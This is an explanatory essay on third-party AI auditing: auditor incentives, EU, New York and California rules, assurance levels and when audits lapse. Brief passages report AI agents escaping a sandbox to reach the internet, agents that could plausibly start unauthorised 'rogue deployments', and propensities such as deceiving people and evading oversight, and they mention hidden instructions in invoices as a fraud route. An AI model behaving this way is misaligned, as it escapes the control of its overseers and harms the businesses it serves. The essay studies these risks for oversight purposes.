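Some supporters of third-party audits want a market of private auditors. Under a proposal from Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, the government would set safety standards and license organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose to take part, and those that were certified would gain some protection from lawsuits. An auditor whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence.

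In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that auditors in such a market would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a more lenient competitor if they disliked a rating. The agencies also had government approval, but any penalty for bad ratings was years away, while a strict agency lost business immediately.

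An invented example shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose an auditor earns £2 million a year from a developer that would leave if the auditor became stricter. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone exposes the lenient audits, which would cost the auditor £50 million. The expected cost of leniency is £500,000 a year, so an auditor that cared only about money would stay lenient. If another body rechecked enough audits to raise the chance of exposure to 5 per cent, the expected cost would be £2.5 million a year, and the auditor would be better off financially if it were strict.

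Brundage and colleagues propose such a body, modelled on the regulator that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff and to leave editorial control with the evaluators. A lenient report would be easier to spot if several groups evaluated the same company.

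Companies and governments could also pay evaluators from a shared fund, a remedy Anthropic has endorsed. A fund would not be enough if developers still chose their own evaluators, because evaluators would have to please developers to get the next job. Assigning evaluators at random would solve that problem, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods.

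His objection is strong against Fathom's proposal, which relies on that competition, but weaker against third-party audits in general. The body that ran the fund could assign auditors at random while giving more work to those whose findings held up when others rechecked them. Auditors would then compete on accuracy, though only on matters that someone can recheck. For rare catastrophes, the body would have to judge the quality of an auditor's evidence and reasoning, since years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the audits were good.

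## Finding out which audits the law already requires

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to allow outside evaluations, and each negotiated what the evaluators could see. A law can make audits mandatory, but usually only for some systems and some risks. Most laws on AI audits apply because of one or two determinants, such as a system's use or the number of people it reaches, so a company can use these to work out whether it must have an audit. It should then check which determinants the required audit leaves out, because nobody has to examine those unless another law covers them.

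### Uses that the EU treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly based on its use. One list covers uses in areas such as hiring, education, policing and public benefits, and another covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A model would be high-risk if it recommended refusing a disability claim, but not if it only drafted the benefits department's newsletter.

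Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a compliance audit that covers risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses itself. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body, as many medical devices already are under their own rules. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's duties for high-risk systems as mostly self-regulatory.

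A public body that uses a high-risk system must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, including which groups it could harm. Officials do this themselves, as with Canada's questionnaire. Between them, the benefits department and its supplier would therefore have to consider most of the relevant factors, from training data to the affected population, but an outsider might never check their answers.

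These duties do not apply yet. An amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### The most capable general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single use, so the EU AI Act addresses the model itself. According to *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. The recital also mentions autonomy, access to tools, release strategy and how easily someone could remove the guardrails.

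The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a set threshold, though compute is an imperfect sign of capability. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include its size, training data, test results, tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market.

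Providers of designated models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

Most of the detail is in the AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can follow it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence that they do. Developers that don't sign it have to demonstrate compliance another way.

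The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code lists possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors. The next table compares this list with the causal framework of Sharkey and colleagues.

| Determinant in the causal framework | In the code's list of risk sources | Elsewhere in the safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Affordances | Tools, computing power, control of physical systems, level of human oversight | Part of model evaluations |
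| Absolute capabilities and propensities | Hacking, deceiving people, evading oversight; discriminatory bias, seeking power | Part of model evaluations |
| Mechanistic structure | Only a lack of explainability | Evaluators may get access to internal activity |
| Learning | Only the ability to learn new tasks | Developer describes its training method to the regulator |
| Effective compute and training data | Not listed | Developer describes the data and checks it for tampering |
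| Security | Theft, weak infrastructure, removable guardrails | A separate set of security commitments |
| Deployment design | Release strategy, number of users | Staged release is one suggested safeguard |
| Training-experiment design | Not listed | Lighter tests at chosen points in development |
| Governance and institutions | Not listed | Rules on responsibilities, resources and risk culture |

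The code's list covers the factors closest to a model's behaviour most fully, but includes few of their causes. A developer using it would check whether a model tends to deceive people, but the list would not lead them to check whether a badly designed reward had taught it to. Other parts of the code fill some of these gaps, especially on governance.

In other respects, the list is broader than the nine determinants. It includes parts of the deployment context, namely the vulnerability of the environment a model could affect, the model's interactions with other AI systems, and the balance between attackers and defenders. The code also distinguishes the ability to use tools from access to them, much as Sharkey and colleagues do.

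### When the code requires an outsider

The code is strictest about model evaluations. A developer must involve qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched for them early and found none. A public call open for 20 business days is one acceptable way to search. A developer that finds no suitable evaluators can use its own tests but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

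The second exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but it gives developers some room to avoid outside scrutiny, because they decide who is qualified and could write a call for evaluators that few organisations can answer. However, the AI Office receives a justification, which it can check against the evaluators who were available.

Evaluators should have adequate access and time. The Commission's chapter gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most risks and methods, five times as long as SecureBio had to test Astra. Because the figure is an example, a shorter test does not automatically break the code.

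After release, developers must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. That would be a considerable improvement on METR's terms with Anthropic, under which Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's reviews altogether.

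The rules for other types of audit are weaker. The code requires an outside security review only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate. It requires protection against insiders and against outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but a developer could meet that standard and still be vulnerable to attack by a government. It requires outside assurance of governance only "as appropriate", and it has no general requirement for an outside audit of deployment decisions or training plans.

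The full risk assessment is due before a model goes on the market, with lighter tests during development. This leaves another gap, because a research model that nobody plans to release, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, might never go through the full assessment.

### Platforms that reach 45 million people

The EU's Digital Services Act bases its heaviest duties on reach. They apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. If two video sites used identical software to recommend clips but only one met the threshold, only that one would have these duties.

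Article 34 requires the larger site to assess risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children or mental health. It must consider how five factors influence those risks:

- recommendation systems and other algorithms
- content moderation
- terms of use and their enforcement
- the selection and display of advertisements
- the site's handling of data

The list covers many of the factors that determine how a recommendation system affects its users. It covers in less detail how a developer trained the underlying model and whether someone could steal it, which is understandable because the law is about content.

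Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the platform's expense. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee cannot depend on the result. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the recommended measures or explain why it won't.

This is mainly a compliance audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that it checks whether platforms meet the Act's requirements. A video site could therefore pass even if its recommendations harm some teenagers.

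### New York City's test of a narrow mandate

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring software. These audits concentrate on one determinant, the affected population, and consider only people's sex, race and ethnicity.

Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have needed an independent bias audit every year. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that two employers could use identical models and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

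The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group the tool selects most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 |

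US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although the figure might help an applicant sue under another law.

Missing data can change the result. If the tool also rejected 20 people who had not given their sex, the women's ratio could be from 0.67 (if all 20 were women) to 0.96 (if all were men). Gerchick and colleagues found that the published audits often had enough missing data to hide a ratio below 0.8.

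For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but the employer may use a different cutoff. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top ten scorers and eight of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

Even an accurate ratio does not measure whether the tool chooses suitable people, because a program that picked applicants at random would usually score close to 1 if there were enough of them. The law also does not require tests for discrimination by age or disability, or a review of the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

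### What employers and the city did

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and contacted employers, which left them with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published a report.

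The researchers could not conclude that employers without a report had broken the law. Those employers might not use such a tool, might have decided the law didn't apply, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

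The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, whereas auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it. These accounts of confidential work are hearsay, but employers do have an incentive to withhold poor results. Publishing one could expose them to a costly discrimination case, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

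The study took place only a few months after the law came into force, covered employers that tend to recruit university graduates, and could not detect notices sent privately to applicants. But a longer search by Gerchick and colleagues had a similar result. By November 2024, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

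The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

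The law firm DLA Piper advises employers, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the risk of stricter enforcement. The figures are still a serious criticism of the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. New York's experience supports his warning, but it is a better reason to close loopholes than to leave audits voluntary. The city could require every employer that uses hiring software, including those that consider themselves exempt, to file a short statement in a public register. Inspectors could then check a sample of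 the exemptions, which they can't do now because they don't know who has claimed one.

### California's rules for auditors

California has so far done more to regulate auditors than to require audits. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to commission an audit, although having one may reduce a developer's liability for harm.

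Registration becomes compulsory in January 2029, but an order that Newsom signed on 18 September brought forward some of the two laws' deadlines by about a year. Auditors will not be allowed to review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial interest could impair their judgement. The rules cover audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of whether a model can break into computer networks might not be covered if no state law required it.

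California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The requirement depends on both the system's use (companionship) and the people it affects (children).

California may soon go much further. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts, who proposed compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026), the state would also set minimum standards and could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. The proposal would require outside review of training plans, which the EU's code does not.

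To address the problem of companies choosing their own examiners, the panel also suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning evaluations to them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These recommendations are not law. Legislators could start introducing bills on 7 December.

### New York State and Washington

New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It relies on developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and does not require outside audits.

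The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require independent audits of the largest AI companies. An outside organisation would decide whether a company's safety measures keep the risk of catastrophe at an acceptable level. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. Supporters were still asking for a committee vote in autumn 2026. Because the audits would concern catastrophic risk, a company could pass one even if its model discriminated against job applicants.

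The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not break the law.

### The position in December 2026

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Requirement | Who carries it out | Largely unexamined | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use | Conformity assessment | Usually the provider | Abilities unrelated to the intended use | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
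| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Capability and reach | Model evaluation and security measures | Developer; outside evaluators under the code | Training design; each customer's own set-up | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | Reach | Risk assessment and yearly compliance audit | Platform, then an independent auditor | Model training and theft | In force |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Use, and the weight given to the tool | Yearly bias audit | Independent auditor hired by the employer | Everything except results by sex, race and ethnicity | In force, with weak enforcement |
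| California SB 1119 | Use by children | Child safety audit | Independent auditor | Effects on adults | Signed |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None for AI companies | Standards for auditors | Auditors and the state | No determinant has to be examined | Signed; registration due by 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Safety plan and incident reports | Developer | Whatever the developer leaves out | Applies from January 2027 |
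| FRONTIER Act | Size of developer | Audit of safety measures | Independent organisation | Everyday harms | Bill |
| White House accord | Company's signature | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Outside auditor or evaluator | Depends on the company | Voluntary |

These laws can leave a lot unaudited, as the example of a payments agent shows. Paying suppliers is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so a European company could connect an agent to its bank account without a conformity assessment. The developer of the underlying model might have to test the model's hacking skills and protect it from theft. But none of the laws in the table would require anyone to check whether the agent can pay £40,000 without approval. The company would have to arrange that deployment audit on its own initiative, unless its bank or insurer insisted on one.

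## Setting how deep an audit goes and when to repeat it

Laws that require audits usually set an interval, most often a year, and leave the depth largely to the auditor. A year is a long time for a product that changes every week. Anyone who commissions an audit therefore has to decide how much work would justify relying on its conclusion and which changes would make it outdated.

### More scrutiny for more capability or more access

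Sharkey and colleagues argue that the level of auditing should rise with a system's absolute capabilities and with its affordances. If two payments agents have the same tools, the one running on a much better model needs more scrutiny. A company that connects a model to its bank account should also have it audited more closely than before, even if the model hasn't changed. The rule shows which of two systems needs more auditing whenever one is higher on one factor and at least equal on the other.

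The rule doesn't settle which of two systems needs more scrutiny when each is ahead on one factor. Suppose an auditor scores capabilities and affordances from 0 to 10. A research model on an isolated computer gets 9 for capabilities and 2 for affordances. An office agent with a weaker model but access to email, files and payments gets 4 and 6. Adding the scores and multiplying them are both consistent with the rule, but the research model needs more scrutiny if the auditor adds them (11 against 10), and the office agent does if the auditor multiplies them (24 against 18).

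Multiplying the capability and access scores makes sense if an ability can only do harm through some form of access. Adding them is more cautious, because a very capable model keeps a high score even when its access is close to zero. Adding seems right for the most capable models, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it.

The two systems also need different audits, which a single score doesn't show. The research model needs a thorough capability evaluation and a security audit of its isolation, while the office agent mainly needs a deployment audit. It is better to set the depth of each type of audit separately. The rule also leaves out who bears the harm, so the disability benefit system, which has modest abilities and few tools, would get little scrutiny.

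### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade an audit's depth by how much confidence its conclusion deserves. Their AI Assurance Levels apply to the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | What it can expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
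| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Heavy | Obvious gaps and basic failures | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal information about key systems; logs, decision records, interviews | Statements guide the work, but conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results | Long-running concealment, secret training runs |
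| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model; any staff member, process or decision | Little | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Auditors assume the company may try to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

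Suppose a company claims that a committee reviews up-to-date test results before every release. An AAL-1 auditor would read the release policy and interview a few key people. An AAL-2 auditor would also read the committee's records, rerun some of the tests and check that customers get the model the company tested. Neither auditor would be likely to discover a model that the company had kept out of its records. An AAL-3 auditor could discover one by comparing the total computing power used with the amount the known projects needed. An AAL-4 auditor would also test the hardware for tampering, in case the figures for computing power were false.

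The wording of an audit's conclusion should reflect the audit's level. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A reader who remembers only "no evidence" would put too much confidence in a short test.

### Choosing a level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. As an example, they suggest counting a company as leading if any system it produced in the past year was within three months of the best at the time. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report one of the first AAL-1 audits.

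Beyond that, they leave the choice open. They advise a lower level where a mistaken conclusion would do little damage, and a higher one where people are more worried about the risk or the company has strong incentives to cut corners. Considering these incentives is a useful addition to Sharkey and colleagues' rule, because two developers with equally capable models and identical tools may need different levels if one would lose a large contract by reporting a problem.

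They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Moving from the middle of the first range to $1 million adds $550,000. If a wrong conclusion would cause $100 million of damage, the deeper audit pays for itself if it makes a wrong conclusion 0.55 percentage points less likely. If the damage would be $5 million, the reduction has to be 11 percentage points. Few users of an invoice assistant could justify the deeper audit, but they can still ask the question behind the levels, which is what supplier claims they are taking on trust.

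### Why the upper levels are out of reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

One obstacle is that an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing, and small actions can have large consequences. For example, an employee could switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Rewards for whistleblowers and better accounting of computing power would help, but it would still be hard to prove that nobody has hidden anything.

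Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince an auditor is often what a company most needs to protect. Cryptography may eventually help. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but such proofs still need too much computation for practical use at scale. Researchers have also tested a system that keeps the model secret from the evaluator and the test secret from the developer, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

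The auditor would also need to know that the facts still held the next day. Brundage and colleagues suggest embedding auditors in the company, as US regulators do at nuclear plants.

METR's embedded work at Anthropic seems better described as AAL-2 than AAL-3. It has some features of AAL-3, and METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. But an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything, including the model architecture, which Anthropic keeps off limits.

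### Uses and criticisms since January 2026

MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot involving Google DeepMind and MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts prevents a developer from training its model to pass the test, but it would not by itself raise an audit above AAL-1, because the higher levels also require internal records and interviews.

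AVERI also endorsed the bill that became Illinois' SB 315. The law requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). These audits can be shallow or thorough, so a stated assurance level would help people interpret the results.

Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, objects to reinventing such grades. An international accounting standard, ISAE 3000, already distinguishes limited assurance, in which the auditor reports whether anything suggested a serious misstatement, from reasonable assurance, in which the auditor gives a positive opinion. Brown thinks the AI field should adopt this standard and work on the criteria that auditors apply. Brown's firm sells audits, but the argument draws on experience with the Digital Services Act,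 under which the European Commission required reasonable assurance. Auditors could check whether platforms had followed their procedures, but had few agreed criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved.

The objection is partly right. An AAL-3 auditor could establish beyond serious doubt that a model completes 12 of 20 hacking tasks, and people would still disagree about whether 12 is too many. But the AI Assurance Levels add something to the accounting grades because they specify how determined an attempt at deception each audit could withstand. That matters more for a company whose most dangerous system may be unknown to outsiders.

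### Conditions that keep a finding valid

A deep audit can still go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes. The table shows how an auditor might apply this to the payments agent.

| Finding | Conditions | Example of a change that ends it |
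|---|---|---|
| The agent pays at most 0.1% of forged invoices | Same model, prompt, documents and tools; forgeries like those in the test | The developer updates the model |
| The agent can pay out at most £5,000 a day | The payment system enforces the limit | A manager raises the limit |
| Someone would notice a theft within a day | A named manager reads the log daily | That manager leaves |

Attaching conditions to each finding saves work. Raising the daily limit invalidates the second finding but not the first, so the company doesn't have to repeat the test with forged invoices. A lapsed finding may still be true, but the company has no current evidence for it.

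Each finding also needs an expiry date, because conditions outside the company change. If criminals invent a new way to hide text in invoices, the old failure rate may no longer apply, even though the agent is the same. Test methods go out of date too. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so repeating last year's test may not justify as much confidence as it did then.

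METR assessed AI agents inside four leading developers and found that between 16 February and 16 March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR expected the second finding to become much less reassuring within months, and the evidence was already two months old when it published the report on 19 May. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise that ran from August to October.

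A condition is useful only if someone notices when it is no longer met. Researchers are developing ways to use ordinary queries to detect changes to a model's weights, but they have done little work on detecting a new system prompt or filter. A company that rents a model should therefore require the developer by contract to announce every update in advance.

### Matching the schedule to the pace of change

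Periodic reviews happen on a fixed schedule, event-based reviews happen after a particular change or incident, and continuous monitoring uses software to look for changes all the time. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching these to how fast each part of a company or system changes, and also considering how much harm a change could do. The next table extends their advice to the determinants of an AI system's effects.

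| Determinant | Usual pace of change | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Slow, with occasional upheavals | Every six or twelve months, and after a change of leadership |
| Security | Slow, though new flaws can appear any day | Every six or twelve months, after incidents, and continuous monitoring |
| Training design, data and compute | With each training run | Before each run |
| Capabilities and propensities | With each new version | Before release, with small automated tests afterwards |
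| Affordances | At any time | Before planned changes, and continuous monitoring for unplanned ones |
| Deployment context and affected population | Often gradual | Continuous counts of users and uses, with a periodic impact audit |

No single method is enough. With yearly reviews, a change on a random date goes unexamined for six months on average. Event-based reviews depend on someone recognising and reporting the event. Monitoring software can detect only what its makers chose to measure. Companies can also prepare for scheduled visits, which is a reason for occasional unannounced ones.

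For frontier developers, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment by embedded evaluators, with public reports at least quarterly and targeted investigations after serious incidents or important changes. They accept periodic reviews only as a temporary substitute. The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. An evaluator with such a short, fixed period may not have time to explain an unexpected result.

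Repeated reviews also need a safeguard against companies skipping rounds. METR let the developers in its first exercise withdraw without an announcement. If later rounds allowed this, a company could leave just as its results were getting worse, and the public might not find out.

### A change log for one product

Suppose a software firm sells the payments agent to 100 businesses, with limits of £500 a payment and £5,000 a day for each customer. Auditors examine the agent and the firm before launch, and the firm then logs every change.

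| Date | Change | What could be different | Audit to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | New system prompt tells the agent to settle disputes quickly | Readiness to pay doubtful invoices | System evaluation |
| 20 March | New retrieval database adds suppliers' letters | Knowledge, and exposure to hidden instructions | System evaluation |
| 11 May | Fine-tuning on past invoices | Capabilities and propensities, including resistance to fraud | Training design audit beforehand, system evaluation afterwards |
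| 2 July | Browser access | Reachable capabilities, and routes for data to leave | Deployment and security audits, then a system evaluation with the browser |
| 15 September | Growth from 100 to 1,000 customers | Number of people affected, types of invoice | Deployment and impact audits |
| 9 November | New management | Priorities, budgets and who can stop a release | Governance audit |

The model's parameters changed only once, in May, but four of the six log entries are reasons to reopen the system evaluation. Sharkey and colleagues warn that even a new system prompt can change capabilities enough to justify another audit. For the new prompt in this log, the auditor could retest the system only on invoices that involve a dispute or an urgent demand.

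The September entry shows why growth counts as a change. Suppose each customer receives 200 invoices a month, one in 1,000 is a forgery, and the agent pays 0.1 per cent of forgeries. The agent would make a wrongful payment about once every four years with 100 customers, and about once every five months with 1,000. It would need a new system evaluation only if the new customers' invoices differed from those in the test, for example because many were in another language.

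New managers don't immediately change the agent, but the governance auditor should check whether they have kept the safeguards that earlier findings depend on. If they have dismissed the people who read security alerts, the security audit has to be reopened too.

### When to repeat an audit after small changes

A firm that edits its system prompt every week can't afford a full audit each time. Suppose testing one forged invoice costs £2. A full test with 3,000 invoices would cost £6,000, or £312,000 a year if the firm ran it weekly.

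The firm could instead run a short test of 300 new forgeries every week for £31,200 a year, and the full test every quarter for another £24,000 a year. If an edit raised the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the short test would have a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one failure in the first week, and a 95 per cent chance within two. But at the original rate, about a quarter of the short tests would also produce a failure by chance. Following each of those with a full test would add roughly £81,000 a year, bringing the total to about £136,000, which is less than half the cost of weekly full tests.

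The firm should compare each version with the last one that auditors examined, not with the previous week's. Suppose it compares week to week and ignores any increase in the failure rate below 0.1 percentage points. If each weekly edit adds 0.05 points, 20 edits will raise the failure rate from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent without triggering a review.

It also matters who decides that a change is small. The firm pays for a repeat audit, while its customers bear most of the loss from an outdated finding, so the firm has a reason to call every change small. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement yet on which changes to an AI system should trigger recertification. The auditor and the firm can at least agree in advance on a list of which changes need a test. For example, new wording in a greeting might need no test, while any new instruction about payments would need the short one.

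A thief who finds a forgery that works can send it to all 1,000 customers at once, and with a limit of £5,000 each, the loss could reach £5 million in a day. Repeating the original test every week would do little to prevent this. The firm would do better to spend some of the money it saves on people who try to invent new forgeries, and on a way to stop all customers' payments at once. It should also finish reviewing browser access or higher payment limits before allowing either, since it may be unable to recover money that has already left a customer's account.

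## Choosing the audits for a particular risk

The firm that sells the payments agent can't afford every audit that might be useful. It can narrow the choice by starting from one harm and one decision:

1. Name the harm and the decision at stake, including who will decide and when.
2. Write out the path from the determinants to the harm, one link at a time.
3. Mark the determinants that are uncertain, influential and open to change.
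4. Pick the audits whose results could alter the decision.
5. Look for links in the path that none of those audits examines.
6. Agree what each possible result will trigger before any audit begins.

Suppose a customer wants to raise its approval limit from £500 to £5,000 but fears making a large payment to a thief. For that to happen, the thief has to send a convincing forgery, the agent has to accept it, and the payment system has to carry out the order before anyone notices.

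| Determinant | Uncertain? | Influential? | Open to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's response to large forged invoices | Yes, earlier tests used small amounts | Yes | Partly, through the system prompt |
| Enforcement of the limit by the payment system | No, an auditor has just tested it | Yes | Yes |
| Time before someone notices a theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security of the model's weights | Yes | Hardly, since this thief doesn't need them | Only by the developer |

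The customer should therefore commission a system evaluation that uses large forgeries and a deployment audit of how its staff read the payment log. A determinant that nobody can change may still be worth auditing if the company could choose not to use the system.

As a rough example of how an audit can alter a decision, suppose the higher limit would save the customer £8,000 a year if the agent handles large forgeries well, but cost it £60,000 if the agent handles them badly. The manager puts the chance of bad handling at 20 per cent. Without an audit, the manager should refuse to raise the limit, because raising it would lose £5,600 on average (0.8 × £8,000 − 0.2 × £60,000). A perfect audit would let the manager raise the limit only when it is safe, which is worth £6,400 on average. An audit that misses bad handling 30 per cent of the time, but never raises a false alarm, is worth £2,800.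 If it misses bad handling more than about 53 per cent of the time, it is worth nothing, because the manager should refuse even after a pass.

People overlook some links more easily than others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that affordances and deployment context get less systematic attention as sources of risk. People can also leave out a harm because nobody has a test for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's criteria for the harms it tracks, which include an identifiable causal pathway and a capability that the developer can measure. Such criteria keep the list manageable, but a severe harm may need more work because it has no test. An auditor can at least keep such links in the written path and label them "unexamined".

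The last step matters because people who want a project to go ahead can usually find a reason to discount a bad result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* argues that an external audit needs a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that others can act on it. The customer could decide to keep the limit at £500 if even one of 300 trials ends in a payment to a thief.

### Describing the path in words

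None of the nine determinants in Sharkey and colleagues' framework covers who might want to cause harm. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, include this in their analysis of frontier risks, which considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies these three headings and a fourth, societal resilience, to models whose weights anyone can download.

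| Heading | Meaning | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where a system operates and under what constraints | The payment system, its limits and the person who reads the log |
| Threat source | Who or what could set off the harm, including accidents and the system itself | A thief with forged invoices |
| Enabling capability | The ability that makes the harm possible | Turning text in a document into a valid payment order |
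| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Banks' ability to freeze and return stolen money |

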